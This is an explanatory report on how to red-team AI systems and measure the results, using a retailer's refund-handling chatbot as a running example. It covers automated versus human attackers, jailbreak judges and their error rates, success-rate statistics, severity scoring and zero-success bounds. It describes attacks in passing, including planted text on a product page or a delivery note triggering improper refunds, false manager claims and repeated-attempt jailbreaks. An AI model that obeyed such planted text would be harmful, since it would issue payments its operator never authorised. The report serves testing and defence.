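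Microsoft's AI red team concluded from its work on more than 100 products that testers rarely need advanced mathematics. Some research attacks calculate which changes to a prompt will have the most effect, but this usually requires access to the model's internal values, which customers of a commercial model do not have. The team found that simpler methods, such as rewording a request or putting text in an image, often worked just as well. The retailer's attackers would have to rely on such methods.

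The team built PyRIT because people could not try enough prompts by hand, especially when the same prompt could produce different answers. But it considered people essential for some decisions. A doctor can recognise dangerous medical advice that another tester would accept, and a native speaker may notice an insult that a translation hides. The team also wanted people to judge how a chatbot responds to a user in distress, since a reply can be cruel without containing any forbidden words.

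Some failures had little to do with prompts. In one product that processed video, the team found a conventional security flaw in an outdated component. A program that wrote thousands of chat messages would have found it slowly, if at all.

These lessons come from one company's experience and were not tested in a controlled comparison. The models available as attackers were also much weaker then. A 2026 model may well need less help with an unfamiliar language than the team's experience suggests. The need for someone to decide which outcomes are unacceptable has changed less, because that depends on the retailer's business.

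### Comparing people with software

In *AIRTBench*, Dawson, Mulla and colleagues (2025) tested 12 language models on 70 puzzles from a platform run by their employer, the security company Dreadnode. In each puzzle, the model had to attack an AI system to obtain a secret string called a flag. It could write and run code, and had up to 100 steps. Most models made ten attempts at each puzzle.

The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, solved 43 of the 70 puzzles at least once and succeeded in 46.9 percent of its attempts. Its success rate was 62 percent for prompt injection but only 26 percent for exploiting flaws in the surrounding system. That weakness is important for an application like the retailer's, which has a refund service and a database behind the chat.

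The models appeared to be far faster than people. On one of the simpler puzzles, human solvers took 41.6 hours on average, while the models that solved it took between 0.4 and 1.4 minutes. But the human times probably include nights, weekends and long periods when nobody was working on the puzzle. The average for the slowest puzzle was 2,439.9 hours, which is more than 100 days without a break. The claim that models can be thousands of times faster is therefore of little use for estimating how many hours of paid work they would save.

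The models' times can also be misleading. One model solved a very hard puzzle in 0.3 minutes, but in only one of its ten attempts. A team using that model would also pay for the failed attempts, which across the benchmark used almost six times as many tokens as successful ones.

People also solved two puzzles that no model solved. Five of 90 people solved the slowest puzzle, and 99 of 444 solved the other. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones might solve both.

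The comparison has a larger gap that newer models would not close. Each AIRTBench puzzle came with a goal and a flag that proved when someone had reached it. A tester at the retailer has to work out that a refund after 90 days is a failure and that a delivery note might cause it, and AIRTBench does not measure that part of the job.

Wei and colleagues gave their program and three human experts the same limit on the number of prompts. The program found 47 vulnerabilities and the experts found 12. This is better evidence for automation because both the program and the experts had to discover failures without a flag to aim for. But three experts is a small sample, and the same number of prompts may differ in time and cost. The comparison also counted failures in only six categories, so an expert would have received no credit for noticing a problem outside them.

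People also helped the program. Without its starting examples, which came from published research and vulnerability databases, it found only 28 vulnerabilities. Experts also checked and scored its findings. The result supports using software to extend human work more than it supports replacing people.

OWASP's more recent *LLM Exploit Generation Guide 2.0* (2026) compares autonomous AI agents with people using AI against live cybersecurity targets. Both approaches reduced the expertise an attack required, but neither removed the need for it. The autonomous agents often produced noisy, repetitive activity, while attacks guided by people could be quieter. This difference matters for testing alarms, because retailer staff who notice an agent sending 500 similar messages in an hour may still miss a person who sends five well-chosen ones over a week.

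Automated attackers are improving and do not have to be large. The Climbing the Hill attacker that broke 84.1 percent of the AgentDojo scenarios has only about four billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), compared with 35 billion for its target. Its developers trained it on models as recent as GPT-5.6 Terra. Damianakis and Psounis did not include human testers, so their results do not measure how many of those scenarios a skilled person would have broken.

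No test has yet given people and software the same budget on a complete product with known flaws. For now, the retailer should use both. Its staff could spend two days mapping the application and writing attack goals, then let a generator try thousands of variations overnight. In the morning, they should check any serious successes themselves, as suppliers are also expected to do under OWASP's buying criteria. They should then look for near misses, such as refund requests that only the cap blocked. A person who understands the refund system may need only a few more attempts to turn one into a payment.

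## How is an attack counted as a success, and can the count be trusted?

Nobody at the retailer will read every conversation from an overnight run of 1,000 attacks, so the judge is usually a program. Its mistakes directly affect the attack success rate (ASR), and the choice of counting rule can also change the ASR considerably.

### Four kinds of judge

The simplest judge is a rule that searches the reply for certain words. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) reports that early jailbreak studies often counted an attack as successful if the reply did not begin with a stock refusal. On the retailer's assistant, such a rule would miscount both failed and successful attacks. It would count a polite restatement of the 30-day limit as a successful attack because the reply contains no refusal phrase. It could also count a reply as a refusal if it begins "I'm sorry about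 the shoes" and then confirms an improper £80 refund.

These rules are still common. Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026), in *When Scanners Lie*, classed 82 percent of garak's built-in judges as rule-based. They ran 25 of garak's attack categories against three models, collected about 23,000 responses, and had a language model judge them as well. The model disagreed with garak's judges on more than 5 percent of the responses in 22 categories, and on more than half in six. Disagreement does not show which judge was wrong, so the researchers used a third model as the reference. Replacing the judges in the unstable categories raised accuracy against this reference from 72 to 89 percent, but this mainly measures agreement with another model.

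garak's *Detector Quality Metrics*, a documentation page, acknowledges that the project has not tested all its detectors against labelled examples. One detector looks for a marker that a well-known jailbreak tells the model to print, so it can miss a model that complies without printing the marker.

A trained classifier is a model fine-tuned for one sorting task. Mu warns against relying on classifiers that detect toxic language, because a reply can be toxic without fulfilling the request, or harmful in neutral language. The retailer's improper refund, for example, would probably come with a friendly message. The HarmBench classifier suits jailbreaks better because its developers trained it to recognise whether a reply carries out a particular harmful request. In *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, Gao (2026) compared its verdicts with human labels on 596 responses. It caught 97 percent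 of the successful attacks but wrongly flagged about 16 percent of the failed ones as successful.

The third option is to give a general language model written instructions for judging whether an attack succeeded. Gao tried three small models, which missed between 35 and 94 percent of the successful attacks. He did not tune the instructions, so better instructions might have helped.

Mu's results with a larger model are more encouraging. He tested six judging methods on two sets of human-labelled responses, using the same 27-billion-parameter model for the five methods that needed one. The most accurate method, JADES, breaks a harmful request into smaller questions and scores the reply on each. StrongReject, which checks for a refusal and then rates how specific and convincing the reply is, came second. Methods that relied on a single overall verdict did worse. JADES's designers also created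 one of the two datasets, but JADES came first on the other too.

| Judge | Study | Responses labelled | Successes missed | Failures wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | Gao | 596 | 3% | 16% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, a general model | Gao | 596 | 83% | 1% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, a general model | Gao | 596 | 35% | 13% |
| JailbreakBench, one overall verdict | Mu | 330 | 25% | 12% |
| JADES, several smaller questions | Mu | 330 | 8% | 4% |

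The error rates in the table are calculated from the two studies' published figures. Accuracy alone can hide such errors. JailbreakBench matched the human labels on 85.5 percent of the 330 responses, but only 73 of the attacks had succeeded, so a judge that labelled every attack a failure would have scored 78 percent. More than a third of the attacks that JailbreakBench flagged as successful had failed.

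Error rates also vary by subject. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) checked a combination of three automated evaluators against 600 human-labelled examples. The combination matched the human labels on 89 percent of the examples but missed 23.6 percent of the real jailbreaks. It missed 33 percent in biology and 11.4 percent in cybersecurity. It wrongly counted fewer than 3 percent of failed attacks as jailbreaks in every area except chemical threats, where the figure was 7.6 percent.

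Human judgement is the usual reference, but people make mistakes and disagree about borderline replies. Three annotators labelled each response in one of Mu's datasets, and their agreement was 0.823 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. In a check by Gao, two people disagreed on five of 80 responses. In two of the five, an opening refusal misled one of them, although harmful content followed. The retailer's annotators would also need to know its refund policy, because an improper refund can look like good service.

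*A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026) reports the most pessimistic results. It compared four automated judges with 6,642 human labels and found that the judges did little better than chance on average. However, people labelled only responses that another judge had already flagged as harmful. This excluded most of the plain refusals, which are easy to judge and make up much of a normal run. The result therefore applies to difficult cases and is weak evidence of accuracy over a whole run. Difficult cases still matter, because an automated attacker that stops as soon as a judge reports success will tend to collect them.

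Adding more judges may not help much. Schwinn and colleagues found that, for some types of request, the judges agreed almost unanimously and were consistently wrong.

### Checking what changed

The retailer can avoid many of these errors by checking the payments ledger. Suppose the assistant issues an improper refund, and a guardrail then replaces its reply with a refusal. Anyone judging only the conversation would record a failed attack, but the ledger would show the refund.

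*SynChain* (2026), a study of attacks on agents that operate computers, offers some evidence for judging actions. Its judge was a language model that looked for signs that the agent had carried out the attack. People independently reviewed 100 records of what the agents had done and agreed with the judge on 96. The judge missed no successes but counted four failed attacks as successes. The sample was small and came from one kind of system, so these error rates may not apply to the retailer.

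A ledger check can also go wrong. If the payment system processes refunds overnight, checking the ledger one minute after the conversation will miss all of them. The legitimate refund that testers issue before an attack would reveal this mistake. A judge of free text is much harder to check, because there are many ways to word a reply.

Some failures, such as a false promise about returns, leave no entry in the ledger, so the retailer still needs a person or a model to check the replies for them.

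### How judge errors distort a low success rate

Suppose 20 of 1,000 attempts really succeed, a rate of 2 percent. The judge catches 80 percent of the successes (its sensitivity) and wrongly flags 3 percent of the failures (its false-positive rate), so it flags 16 successes and about 29 failures. The measured attack success rate (ASR) is therefore about 4.5 percent, more than twice the true rate, even though the judge classifies about 97 percent of attempts correctly.

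False alarms outnumber real successes here because far more attacks fail than succeed. Even if no attack succeeded, this judge would report an ASR of about 3 percent. If a fix cut the true rate from 2 percent to 0.5 percent, the reported rate would fall only from 4.5 to 3.4 percent, and the developers might think the fix had barely worked.

If the team knows the judge's error rates, it can correct the result:

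true rate = (reported rate − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

In this example, (0.0454 − 0.03) / (0.80 − 0.03) gives 0.02, the true rate of 2 percent. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends estimating the error rates from a calibration set, a sample that both people and the judge have labelled. It also recommends a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty from that sample.

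That uncertainty can be large. Suppose people check 200 failed attacks and find that the judge wrongly flagged six as successes, or 3 percent. The 95 percent confidence interval for the false-positive rate runs from about 1.4 to 6.4 percent. The formula gives a corrected ASR of about 4 percent at the lower end and a negative number at the upper end, which means the data are compatible with no successes.

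When the judge flags only a few attacks, it is better for people to check every flag. The retailer's staff could read the 45 flagged conversations and confirm 16 successes. Dividing 16 by the sensitivity of 0.80 gives an estimate of 20 successes, without using the false-positive rate. The sensitivity is harder to measure, because the four missed successes are somewhere among about 955 unflagged conversations. The team can estimate it by giving the judge known successes and counting how many it flags, provided they resemble the ones in the run.

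Gao suggests a simpler correction for classifiers that flag too much, which is to multiply the reported ASR by the judge's precision, the share of its flags that are correct. In the retailer's run, this would give 1.6 percent, because it removes false alarms but doesn't add back missed successes. Precision also depends on how often attacks succeed, so the team can't apply the precision from a published test to a run with a very different success rate.

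The judge's sensitivity and false-positive rate can change too. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) advises against applying error rates measured on one model's answers to another model's answers unless there is reason to think the rates are the same. If the retailer switches to a model that apologises more often, it should check the judge again.

### One log, several success rates

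A per-attempt ASR is successes divided by attempts. A per-goal ASR is goals reached divided by total goals, so it tends to rise when testers make more attempts per goal. For a best-of-k rate, testers report the number of attempts each goal received, k, and count a goal as reached if at least one attempt succeeds.

If every attempt has an independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is:

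1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt has a 3 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one of 50 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.97^50, or about 78 percent. The retailer could therefore report an ASR of 3 percent or 78 percent for the same assistant. The 3 percent figure is more relevant if an attacker gets one try, and the 78 percent figure if they can keep opening new chats.

The formula fails if it is applied to an average across goals with very different success rates. Suppose the retailer tests 20 goals with 50 attempts each. One goal works 60 percent of the time and the other 19 never work. The average is still 3 percent per attempt, but the best-of-50 rate is 5 percent, because testers reach only one goal in 20. The team should therefore apply the formula to each goal separately and then average the results. It should also check that the attempts are independent. If the assistant gives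 the same answer every time, 50 identical messages amount to one attempt.

False positives build up the same way. With a 3 percent false-positive rate and independent errors, a judge would wrongly report at least one success on 78 percent of goals after 50 failed attempts at each. Schwinn and colleagues saw a similar effect with Best-of-N, an attack that makes up to 10,000 attempts per request. In one comparison of attacks, it had the highest reported ASR, but the lowest after they multiplied each rate by the judge's precision. They recommend collecting several flagged responses for each goal instead of stopping at the first.

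Tools do not always make their rule for counting a success obvious. According to its package page, garak marks a result as FAIL if any attempt produces bad behaviour, and also gives the failure rate. A manager who sees only FAIL cannot tell whether the attack worked once or every time.

### When two success rates can be compared

In *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026), Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, all Microsoft employees, argue that many published comparisons of attack success rates (ASRs) do not support the conclusions people draw from them. They treat an ASR as an estimate of an underlying probability. To define that probability, testers have to state what counts as success, which goals they are sampling and what the attacker is allowed to do.

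They set two conditions for a meaningful comparison. The first, conceptual coherence, is that the underlying probabilities are worth comparing. In their analogy, a medical trial fails this condition if it compares two-year survival under one treatment with three-year survival under another. The second, measurement validity, is that each test measures its probability accurately. Stanford AIMS Lab now teaches both conditions in its textbook chapter *Application*.

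In one of their examples, a study reported an ASR of 89 percent for its own jailbreak method and 31 percent for an older one. For each request, the researchers sampled 392 responses with the new method and used another model to pick the most promising, but sampled only one response with the older method. Even an attack with a 1 percent chance of working per attempt has a 98 percent chance of working at least once in 392 independent attempts.

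Chouldechova and colleagues also sent harmful requests, without any jailbreak, to an older model, Llama 2 7B. They sent each request 50 times, using a setting that made the model's answers vary widely. For 83 percent of the requests, at least one response counted as a success. In an earlier study, the best of 17 jailbreak methods had scored 88 percent on the same model with about 50 attempts. The two studies used different judges, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but repetition may explain much of the jailbreak's apparent success.

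Other comparisons fail because the tests are invalid. The earlier study's "harmful" requests included one for tips on using adult dating apps, so some of its recorded successes were harmless answers. Judges can also make different errors on different systems. In a theoretical example, attacks succeed 50 percent of the time on each of two systems, and the judge is 80 percent accurate on both. The judge reports attack success rates of 46 percent for the first system and 60 percent for the second, because on the second it correctly identifies more successful attacks and also mistakes more failed attacks for successes.

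Changing the judge can even reverse which model appears more vulnerable. In one cited experiment, an attack's success rate (ASR) was 24 percent on Claude Haiku and 40 percent on Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a rule-based judge, but 64 percent on Haiku and 36 percent on Sonnet with a ChatGPT judge.

Suppose two vendors test the same version of the retailer's assistant in the same week. Vendor A reports an ASR of 4 percent and Vendor B reports 60 percent. The assistant has not changed, so the gap must come from the tests or from chance.

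| | Vendor A | Vendor B |
|---|---|---|
| Goals | 1,000, from rude poems to refunds | 20, all improper refunds |
| Attempts per goal | 1 | 50 |
| Judge | A language model reads the reply | The payments ledger |
| Result | 40 flagged attempts | 24 refunds, spread over 12 goals |
| Reported ASR | 4% per attempt | 60%, best of 50 |

Vendor B's rate per attempt is 2.4 percent, lower than Vendor A's. But if Vendor A's judge has a sensitivity of 80 percent and a false-positive rate of 3 percent, Vendor A's corrected rate is about 1.3 percent, which is again lower than Vendor B's. The retailer cannot work out a best-of-50 rate for Vendor A, because Vendor A tried each goal only once.

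Even 1.3 and 2.4 percent are not comparable, because one is an average over many kinds of failure and the other covers only refunds. To compare the vendors' skill, the retailer would have to give them the same goals, access and number of attempts, and use the ledger to judge both sets of results. To compare two versions of the assistant, it would also have to test both with the same attacks or with attackers of equal skill.

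Some ASRs are still useful despite this argument, and Chouldechova and colleagues don't apply it to red-teaming that only aims to find examples of failure. Vendor B's 24 refunds are valuable whatever the rate, because the developers can reproduce them and fix the cause. The retailer can also learn from repeating the test after the fix with the same attacks and judge, provided the fix hasn't changed how often the judge makes mistakes.

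### How serious a success is

ASR gives every success the same weight. Suppose 50 of 1,000 attacks on the retailer's assistant succeed. In 45 of them, the assistant writes a rude poem, and in the other five it reveals a customer's address. If the developers block the poems, the ASR falls from 5 percent to 0.5 percent, but the assistant still leaks addresses just as often.

OWASP's Agentic AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) scores the severity of individual findings. Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, dates version 0.8 to 19 March 2026. The system starts with a score from 0 to 10 under version 4.0 of CVSS, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System that security teams use for ordinary software flaws. It then adds an amount for features of an AI agent that could make the flaw more harmful:

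agentic uplift = (10 − CVSS score) × (sum of ten factors / 10) × threat multiplier

AIVSS score = (CVSS score + agentic uplift) × mitigation factor

Each of the ten factors scores 0, 0.5 or 1. The threat multiplier is 1 if attackers already use the flaw, 0.97 if someone has demonstrated it and 0.5 if it is only theoretical. The mitigation factor is 1 for weak or absent protection, 0.83 for partial protection and 0.67 for strong protection that the team has tested.

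Suppose the retailer's testers show that text planted on a product page can trigger an improper refund, and they give the flaw a CVSS score of 6.0. The assistant gets 1 each for acting without approval, taking instructions in ordinary language and keeping notes between conversations. It gets 0.5 each for its tools, its use of context, its variable behaviour and its incomplete logs. It gets 0 for changing identity, working with other agents and modifying itself. The factors add up to 5.

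The uplift is (10 − 6) × 0.5 × 0.97, or 1.94, which gives an AIVSS score of 7.9 with no mitigation. OWASP classes scores from 7.0 to 8.9 as high and those from 4.0 to 6.9 as medium. Partial mitigation would reduce the score to 6.6 and strong mitigation to 5.3, both in the medium band. The 5.3 is below the original CVSS score of 6, which OWASP describes as a floor for the risk. OWASP says the 0.67 factor for strong mitigation is provisional and will be adjusted as organisations report how well their mitigations work.

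The scores are therefore better for sorting findings into bands than for fine comparisons. OWASP tells users to treat 9.4 and 9.7 as equivalent and never to average scores across findings, because equal differences in score do not represent equal differences in harm. It also advises checking what produced a high score. If most of the score comes from the agentic uplift, restricting the agent's tools, memory or freedom to act will usually help more than patching the original flaw.

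AIVSS has no term for the measured ASR. A demonstrated refund attack would get the same score whether it worked in 9 or 90 percent of attempts, as long as the testers answered the other questions the same way. The retailer should therefore report both the severity and the success rate of each finding. It can also estimate the loss from refund attacks. At a 9 percent success rate and £80 per refund, 1,000 attempts would cost about £7,200.

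## What does a run with no successful attacks prove?

Suppose the retailer's testers make 100 attempts to get an improper refund, and the payments ledger shows no such refunds. The measured success rate is zero, but the true rate may be higher. An attack that works once in 200 attempts on average has a 61 percent chance of failing 100 times in a row. A clean run can therefore only set an upper limit on the true rate.

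### The rule of three

If each attempt has an independent chance p of success, the chance that all n attempts fail is (1 − p)^n. With a true rate of 1 percent, 37 percent of 100-attempt runs would be clean, so a clean run would be no surprise. With a true rate of 5 percent, fewer than 1 percent would be. The usual upper limit is the rate at which a clean run has exactly a 5 percent chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

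For 100 attempts, the limit is about 3.0 percent. Dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives almost the same answer, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it to surgeons for any series of more than 30 patients. A surgeon who has not seen a particular complication in 100 operations can't rule out a 3 percent risk of it.

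The 95 percent confidence means that if the true rate were above 3.0 percent, fewer than 5 percent of such runs would be clean. It does not mean there is a 95 percent probability that the rate is below 3.0 percent, which also depends on what the team believed before the test. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that supposedly neutral starting beliefs can give conflicting results. If the retailer starts by treating every rate from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely, its 95 percent limit is 2.9 percent. With the Jeffreys prior, another standard neutral assumption, the limit is 1.9 percent. The article recommends using the available information instead. If the same attacks worked 9 percent of the time last month and the developers have only reworded the system prompt since, the retailer has reason to be more worried than either figure suggests.

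### One category or ten

Suppose the retailer makes 100 attempts in each of ten categories, and all 1,000 fail. The 3.0 percent limit applies to any one category chosen in advance. But each limit has up to a 5 percent chance of being wrong, so the chance that at least one of the ten is wrong could reach 40 percent.

The Bonferroni correction divides the 5 percent equally among the ten categories, so each limit has at most a 0.5 percent chance of error. The formula becomes 1 − 0.005^(1/100), or about 5.2 percent. The retailer can say with 95 percent confidence that none of the ten rates is above 5.2 percent.

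This is more cautious than necessary when no attack succeeds in any category. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that rule-of-three limits are pessimistic and that combining several makes the result more so. The retailer could instead decide before testing to judge all ten categories by the total number of successes. A run with no successes would then support a limit of 3.0 percent for every category at once, because a higher rate in even one category would make 1,000 straight failures unlikely. But a single success in any category would raise all ten limits to about 4.7 percent.

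Pooling the 1,000 attempts reduces the upper limit to 0.3 percent, but that limit applies to the average success rate across the test's mix of attacks, with a tenth from each category. The average would be 0.3 percent if refund attacks succeeded 3 percent of the time and all other attacks failed, so a thief who wanted refunds and used only refund attacks could still succeed 3 percent of the time.

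Even a 0.3 percent success rate can be too high for a busy application. With 1,000 similar hostile attempts a day, it allows three successes, and if each were an £80 refund, the retailer would lose £240 a day. To show that such attackers would succeed no more than about once a year, the retailer would need roughly 1.1 million test attempts with no successes.

### What weakens the limit

These limits assume that the judge detects every success. If it detects only 80 percent, the 3.0 percent limit applies only to detected successes, and the true success rate could be as high as 3.7 percent (0.0295 / 0.80). The difference is fairly small, and the ledger makes it even smaller for refunds.

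Reporting only a clean run, one with no successful attacks, and leaving out the others is even more misleading. If the true attack success rate is 3 percent, a 100-attempt run has about a 5 percent chance of being clean. If the retailer repeats the run on 20 nights with fresh attacks, the chance of at least one clean night is 62 percent.

Similar attacks can weaken the limit even more. Suppose the 100 attempts consist of ten original attacks, or seeds, with ten variants of each. If a claim to be the manager fails, a reworded version will probably fail too, so the second failure adds little information. Statisticians measure this similarity with an intra-cluster correlation, which is 0 if variants of the same seed are no more alike in their results than any other attempts, and 1 if they always succeed or fail together. A standard correction, the design effect, estimates how many independent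 attempts the run is worth:

effective attempts = n / [1 + (variants per seed − 1) × correlation]

With an assumed correlation of 0.5, the 100 attempts count as about 18 (100 / 5.5), and the limit rises to about 15 percent.

That figure is a rough guide, because the design effect is an approximation for variances and a clean run is an extreme case. A beta-binomial model accounts for the correlation directly by giving each seed its own success rate. At a correlation of 0.5 and an average success rate of p, the chance that all ten variants of one seed fail is (1 − p)(1 − p/2)(1 − p/3) and so on to (1 − p/10). Raising this to the tenth power for the ten seeds and setting it equal to 0.05 gives an upper limit on p of about 10 percent.

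| Assumption about the 100 clean attempts | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|
| Independent, and the judge catches everything | 3.0% |
| Independent, but the judge catches 80% of successes | 3.7% |
| Ten seeds with ten variants each, correlation 0.5, beta-binomial model | 10% |
| The same, using the design effect | 15% |
| The same seeds, but all variants of a seed succeed or fail together | 26% |

The retailer can't tell from a clean run which of these rows is right, because estimating the correlation requires results that vary, and here every attempt failed. It would have to estimate the correlation from an earlier run in which some attacks worked.

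Repeating the same attack is still somewhat useful, because a model's answers vary. In *The Instability of Safety* (2025), a single answer from the open model Llama 3.1 8B gave the same verdict as the majority of 20 answers for only 92.5 percent of prompts, and using three answers raised agreement to 95 percent. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) proposes a way to choose which prompts to run more times after a shallow first test. But repeating the manager claim would never reveal that a delivery note can trigger a refund.

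### How much a clean run should change a team's mind

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026), a July paper from APIsec Research Labs, works out how strongly a clean run favours a safe system over an unsafe one, which an upper limit does not show. It also sets three conditions for drawing conclusions from a test. The test must include enough attempts to separate a real difference from chance. Its inputs must represent those the system will receive in use. The system's resistance must also extend beyond the particular prompts in the test, because a model can learn to refuse one wording without becoming safer.

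For the first condition, Kaur compares two possible systems, one with a risky success rate and one with an acceptable rate, usually half as high. The likelihood ratio compares how often each would produce a clean run:

likelihood ratio = [(1 − risky rate) / (1 − acceptable rate)]^n

Suppose the retailer considers a 1 percent attack success rate risky and 0.5 percent acceptable. A risky assistant would withstand all 100 attempts 37 percent of the time, and an acceptable one 61 percent of the time. The ratio of these probabilities is 0.60; a ratio of 1 would mean that the run provided no evidence. If the retailer thought the two rates equally likely before the test, a run with no successful attacks lowers the probability that its assistant is the risky one from 50 to 38 percent.

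Rearranging the formula gives the number of clean attempts needed to reach a chosen ratio, τ:

n = ln τ / ln[(1 − risky rate) / (1 − acceptable rate)]

Kaur derives τ from the team's prior odds and the harm of releasing an unsafe system relative to the harm of an unnecessary delay. A regulator who starts with even odds and considers an unsafe release 100 times as harmful as an unnecessary delay would need a ratio of 0.01. The table shows how many attempts this standard and some weaker ones require.

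| What the clean run should achieve | Risky rate 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halve the odds that the system is risky | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| Give a risky system less than a 5% chance of passing | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| Cut the odds tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Cut the odds a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

For fairly common failures, a reasonable number of extra attempts can supply the missing evidence. For very rare ones, the number needed becomes impractical. If a team can run at most 100,000 independent attempts, a clean run can't halve the odds that the system has the risky rate when that rate is below about one in 72,000. Kaur argues that teams should use other kinds of evidence for harms that might be that rare, without claiming that any particular harm is. The retailer can already get such evidence by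 sending improper requests straight to the refund service and confirming that the code rejects them.

A run with exactly one successful attack can be evidence that a system is acceptable. Suppose attacks succeed 1 percent of the time against a risky system and 0.5 percent of the time against an acceptable one. In 520 attempts, the risky system would produce about five successes and the acceptable one about 2.6, so a single success fits the acceptable system better. With 520 attempts and a risky rate twice the acceptable rate, a clean run is also stronger evidence of safety than one success is of danger whenever the risky rate is above 0.13 percent. This concerns only the overall rate, and the developers would still have to fix the flaw behind the one success.

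### What Kaur found in current practice

Kaur applied these calculations to eight public test suites of 250 to 2,100 prompts each. AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests, could support a tenfold change in the odds if a risky model had a 1 percent chance of answering each request harmfully. If that chance were 0.1 percent, the model would have a 59 percent chance of giving no harmful answers to the whole set.

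Comparing two models' harm rates is harder than setting an upper limit on one model's rate. If one model gives harmful answers to 1 percent of prompts and another to 0.5 percent, AdvBench would detect the difference only 23 percent of the time. The largest suite would detect it 59 percent of the time, and reaching 80 percent would take about 3,700 prompts for each model. Some of the suites are also poorly suited to this analysis. XSTest, for example, mostly measures whether a model refuses harmless requests. Kaur assumed the harm rates instead of measuring them, so the results show what suites of these sizes can detect and don't measure any model's safety.

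Kaur also reviewed nine public documents about leading models and found only one result with exact numbers for both harmful cases and tests. It came from Anthropic's report on Claude 2, in which the model gave a worse answer than a standard refusal on four of 328 prompts. The 95 percent interval for the share of such prompts is 0.33 to 3.09 percent. But Anthropic sampled five answers per prompt, or 1,640 in total, and did not report how many were harmful. Readers therefore can't calculate the rate per answer, which is relevant because users receive individual answers.

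On the second condition, Kaur compared prompts from AdvBench and another suite, HarmBench, with 9,089 messages that people had sent to chatbots. The test prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real messages. This shows the suites are a poor sample of ordinary use, but attackers' messages might be much more like the test prompts. Kaur knew of no large public collection of real attacks to check this against.

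More attempts of the same kind would not solve this problem. If a test never includes photos, even a million failed attacks give no upper limit on how often attacks hidden in photos succeed. The third condition has the same difficulty. Kaur relies here on other researchers, who found that models which refuse a request may answer it when it is put in the past tense, in another language or in code.

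### Better attackers as a substitute for more attempts

Kaur extends the formula to skilled testers by replacing the two success rates with the chance that a whole campaign would break a risky system and the chance that it would break an acceptable one. If those chances are 90 and 10 percent, one failed campaign cuts the odds that the system is risky by a factor of nine. With a fixed set of prompts that succeeds against a risky system in 0.1 percent of attempts, the same reduction would take about 4,400 clean attempts. If the chances are 90 and 85 percent, a failed campaign cuts the odds by only a third, because the testers break almost everything they attack. A reader cannot see this difference from the attack success rate alone.

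The campaign counts as one attempt, however many messages it contains, because the tester uses each reply to plan the next message. To count a second attempt, the team has to start again with a different tester and no shared notes.

To estimate the first chance, the retailer could switch off the ownership check on a copy of its refund service and count how many testers exploit it. Kaur calls such a system a positive control and says laboratories almost never report the results of one. Positive controls are useful, but a small trial gives an imprecise estimate. If nine of ten testers succeed, the 95 percent interval for their success rate runs from about 55 to almost 100 percent. If the true rate is 55 percent and the chance of breaking an acceptable system is 10 percent, a failed campaign would cut the odds by a factor of only about two, instead of nine. The testers may also find the planted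 flaw more easily than the ones the retailer doesn't know about.

### How far to trust the calculation

The mathematics is sound and, as Kaur says, elementary. But the boundary between feasible and infeasible tests is less exact than the paper suggests, because it depends on the team's choices. Defining an acceptable rate as a tenth of the risky rate instead of half would reduce the required attempts by 44 percent. The ceiling of 100,000 attempts is also an assumption. At the earlier price of a penny per question, 100,000 simple attempts would cost the retailer £1,000, and a million would cost £10,000.

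Independence is the harder assumption to satisfy, because generated attacks are often variations on a few ideas. Kaur recommends a beta-binomial model for such clusters. The attempt counts in the table above don't account for clustering, so they are best read as minimums.

The calculation also uses only the final verdict on each attempt. Two attacks that each failed once count the same, even if one works once in 50 attempts and the other once in a billion. Researchers who forecast rare failures try to use the information that the verdict leaves out.

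### Forecasting failures that the test did not find

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, start with each query's elicitation probability, the chance that the model's answer to that query will show the unwanted behaviour. They convert each probability p to a score, −log(−log p), and take the ten highest scores in the test. For many kinds of data, the extreme values follow a simple pattern:

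log(share of queries above a score) ≈ a × score + b

The researchers fit this straight line to the ten points and extend it. To forecast the worst of 100,000 queries from a test of 1,000, they read off the score that only one query in 100,000 should exceed, then convert that score back to a probability.

In their main experiment, a model wrote 100,000 queries on each of 19 topics involving dangerous chemicals or biological agents. The researchers used small samples of these queries to forecast the worst result in larger ones. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst result in 90,000, 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, compared with 72 percent across a wider range of sample sizes. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some errors must have been much larger. Forecasts were too low 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a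 simpler method that fitted a normal curve to all the scores.

Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific sentence, which takes little computation but misses other harmful answers. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled complete answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched them for a key ingredient or step. The average error was only a factor of about 1.5, over at most 10,000 queries. None of the experiments changed the kind of query or included attackers who adapt to the model.

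Later results are mixed. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) tested the method on real user messages labelled toxic in a dataset, and measured the chance that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. For all 11 models, the typical forecast was too low at some deployment sizes. At each model's worst size, the true value was between 5 and 246 times the forecast. The test was severe because each forecast used only 44 messages. With 5,000 messages, forecasts of a similar score were slightly too high on average.

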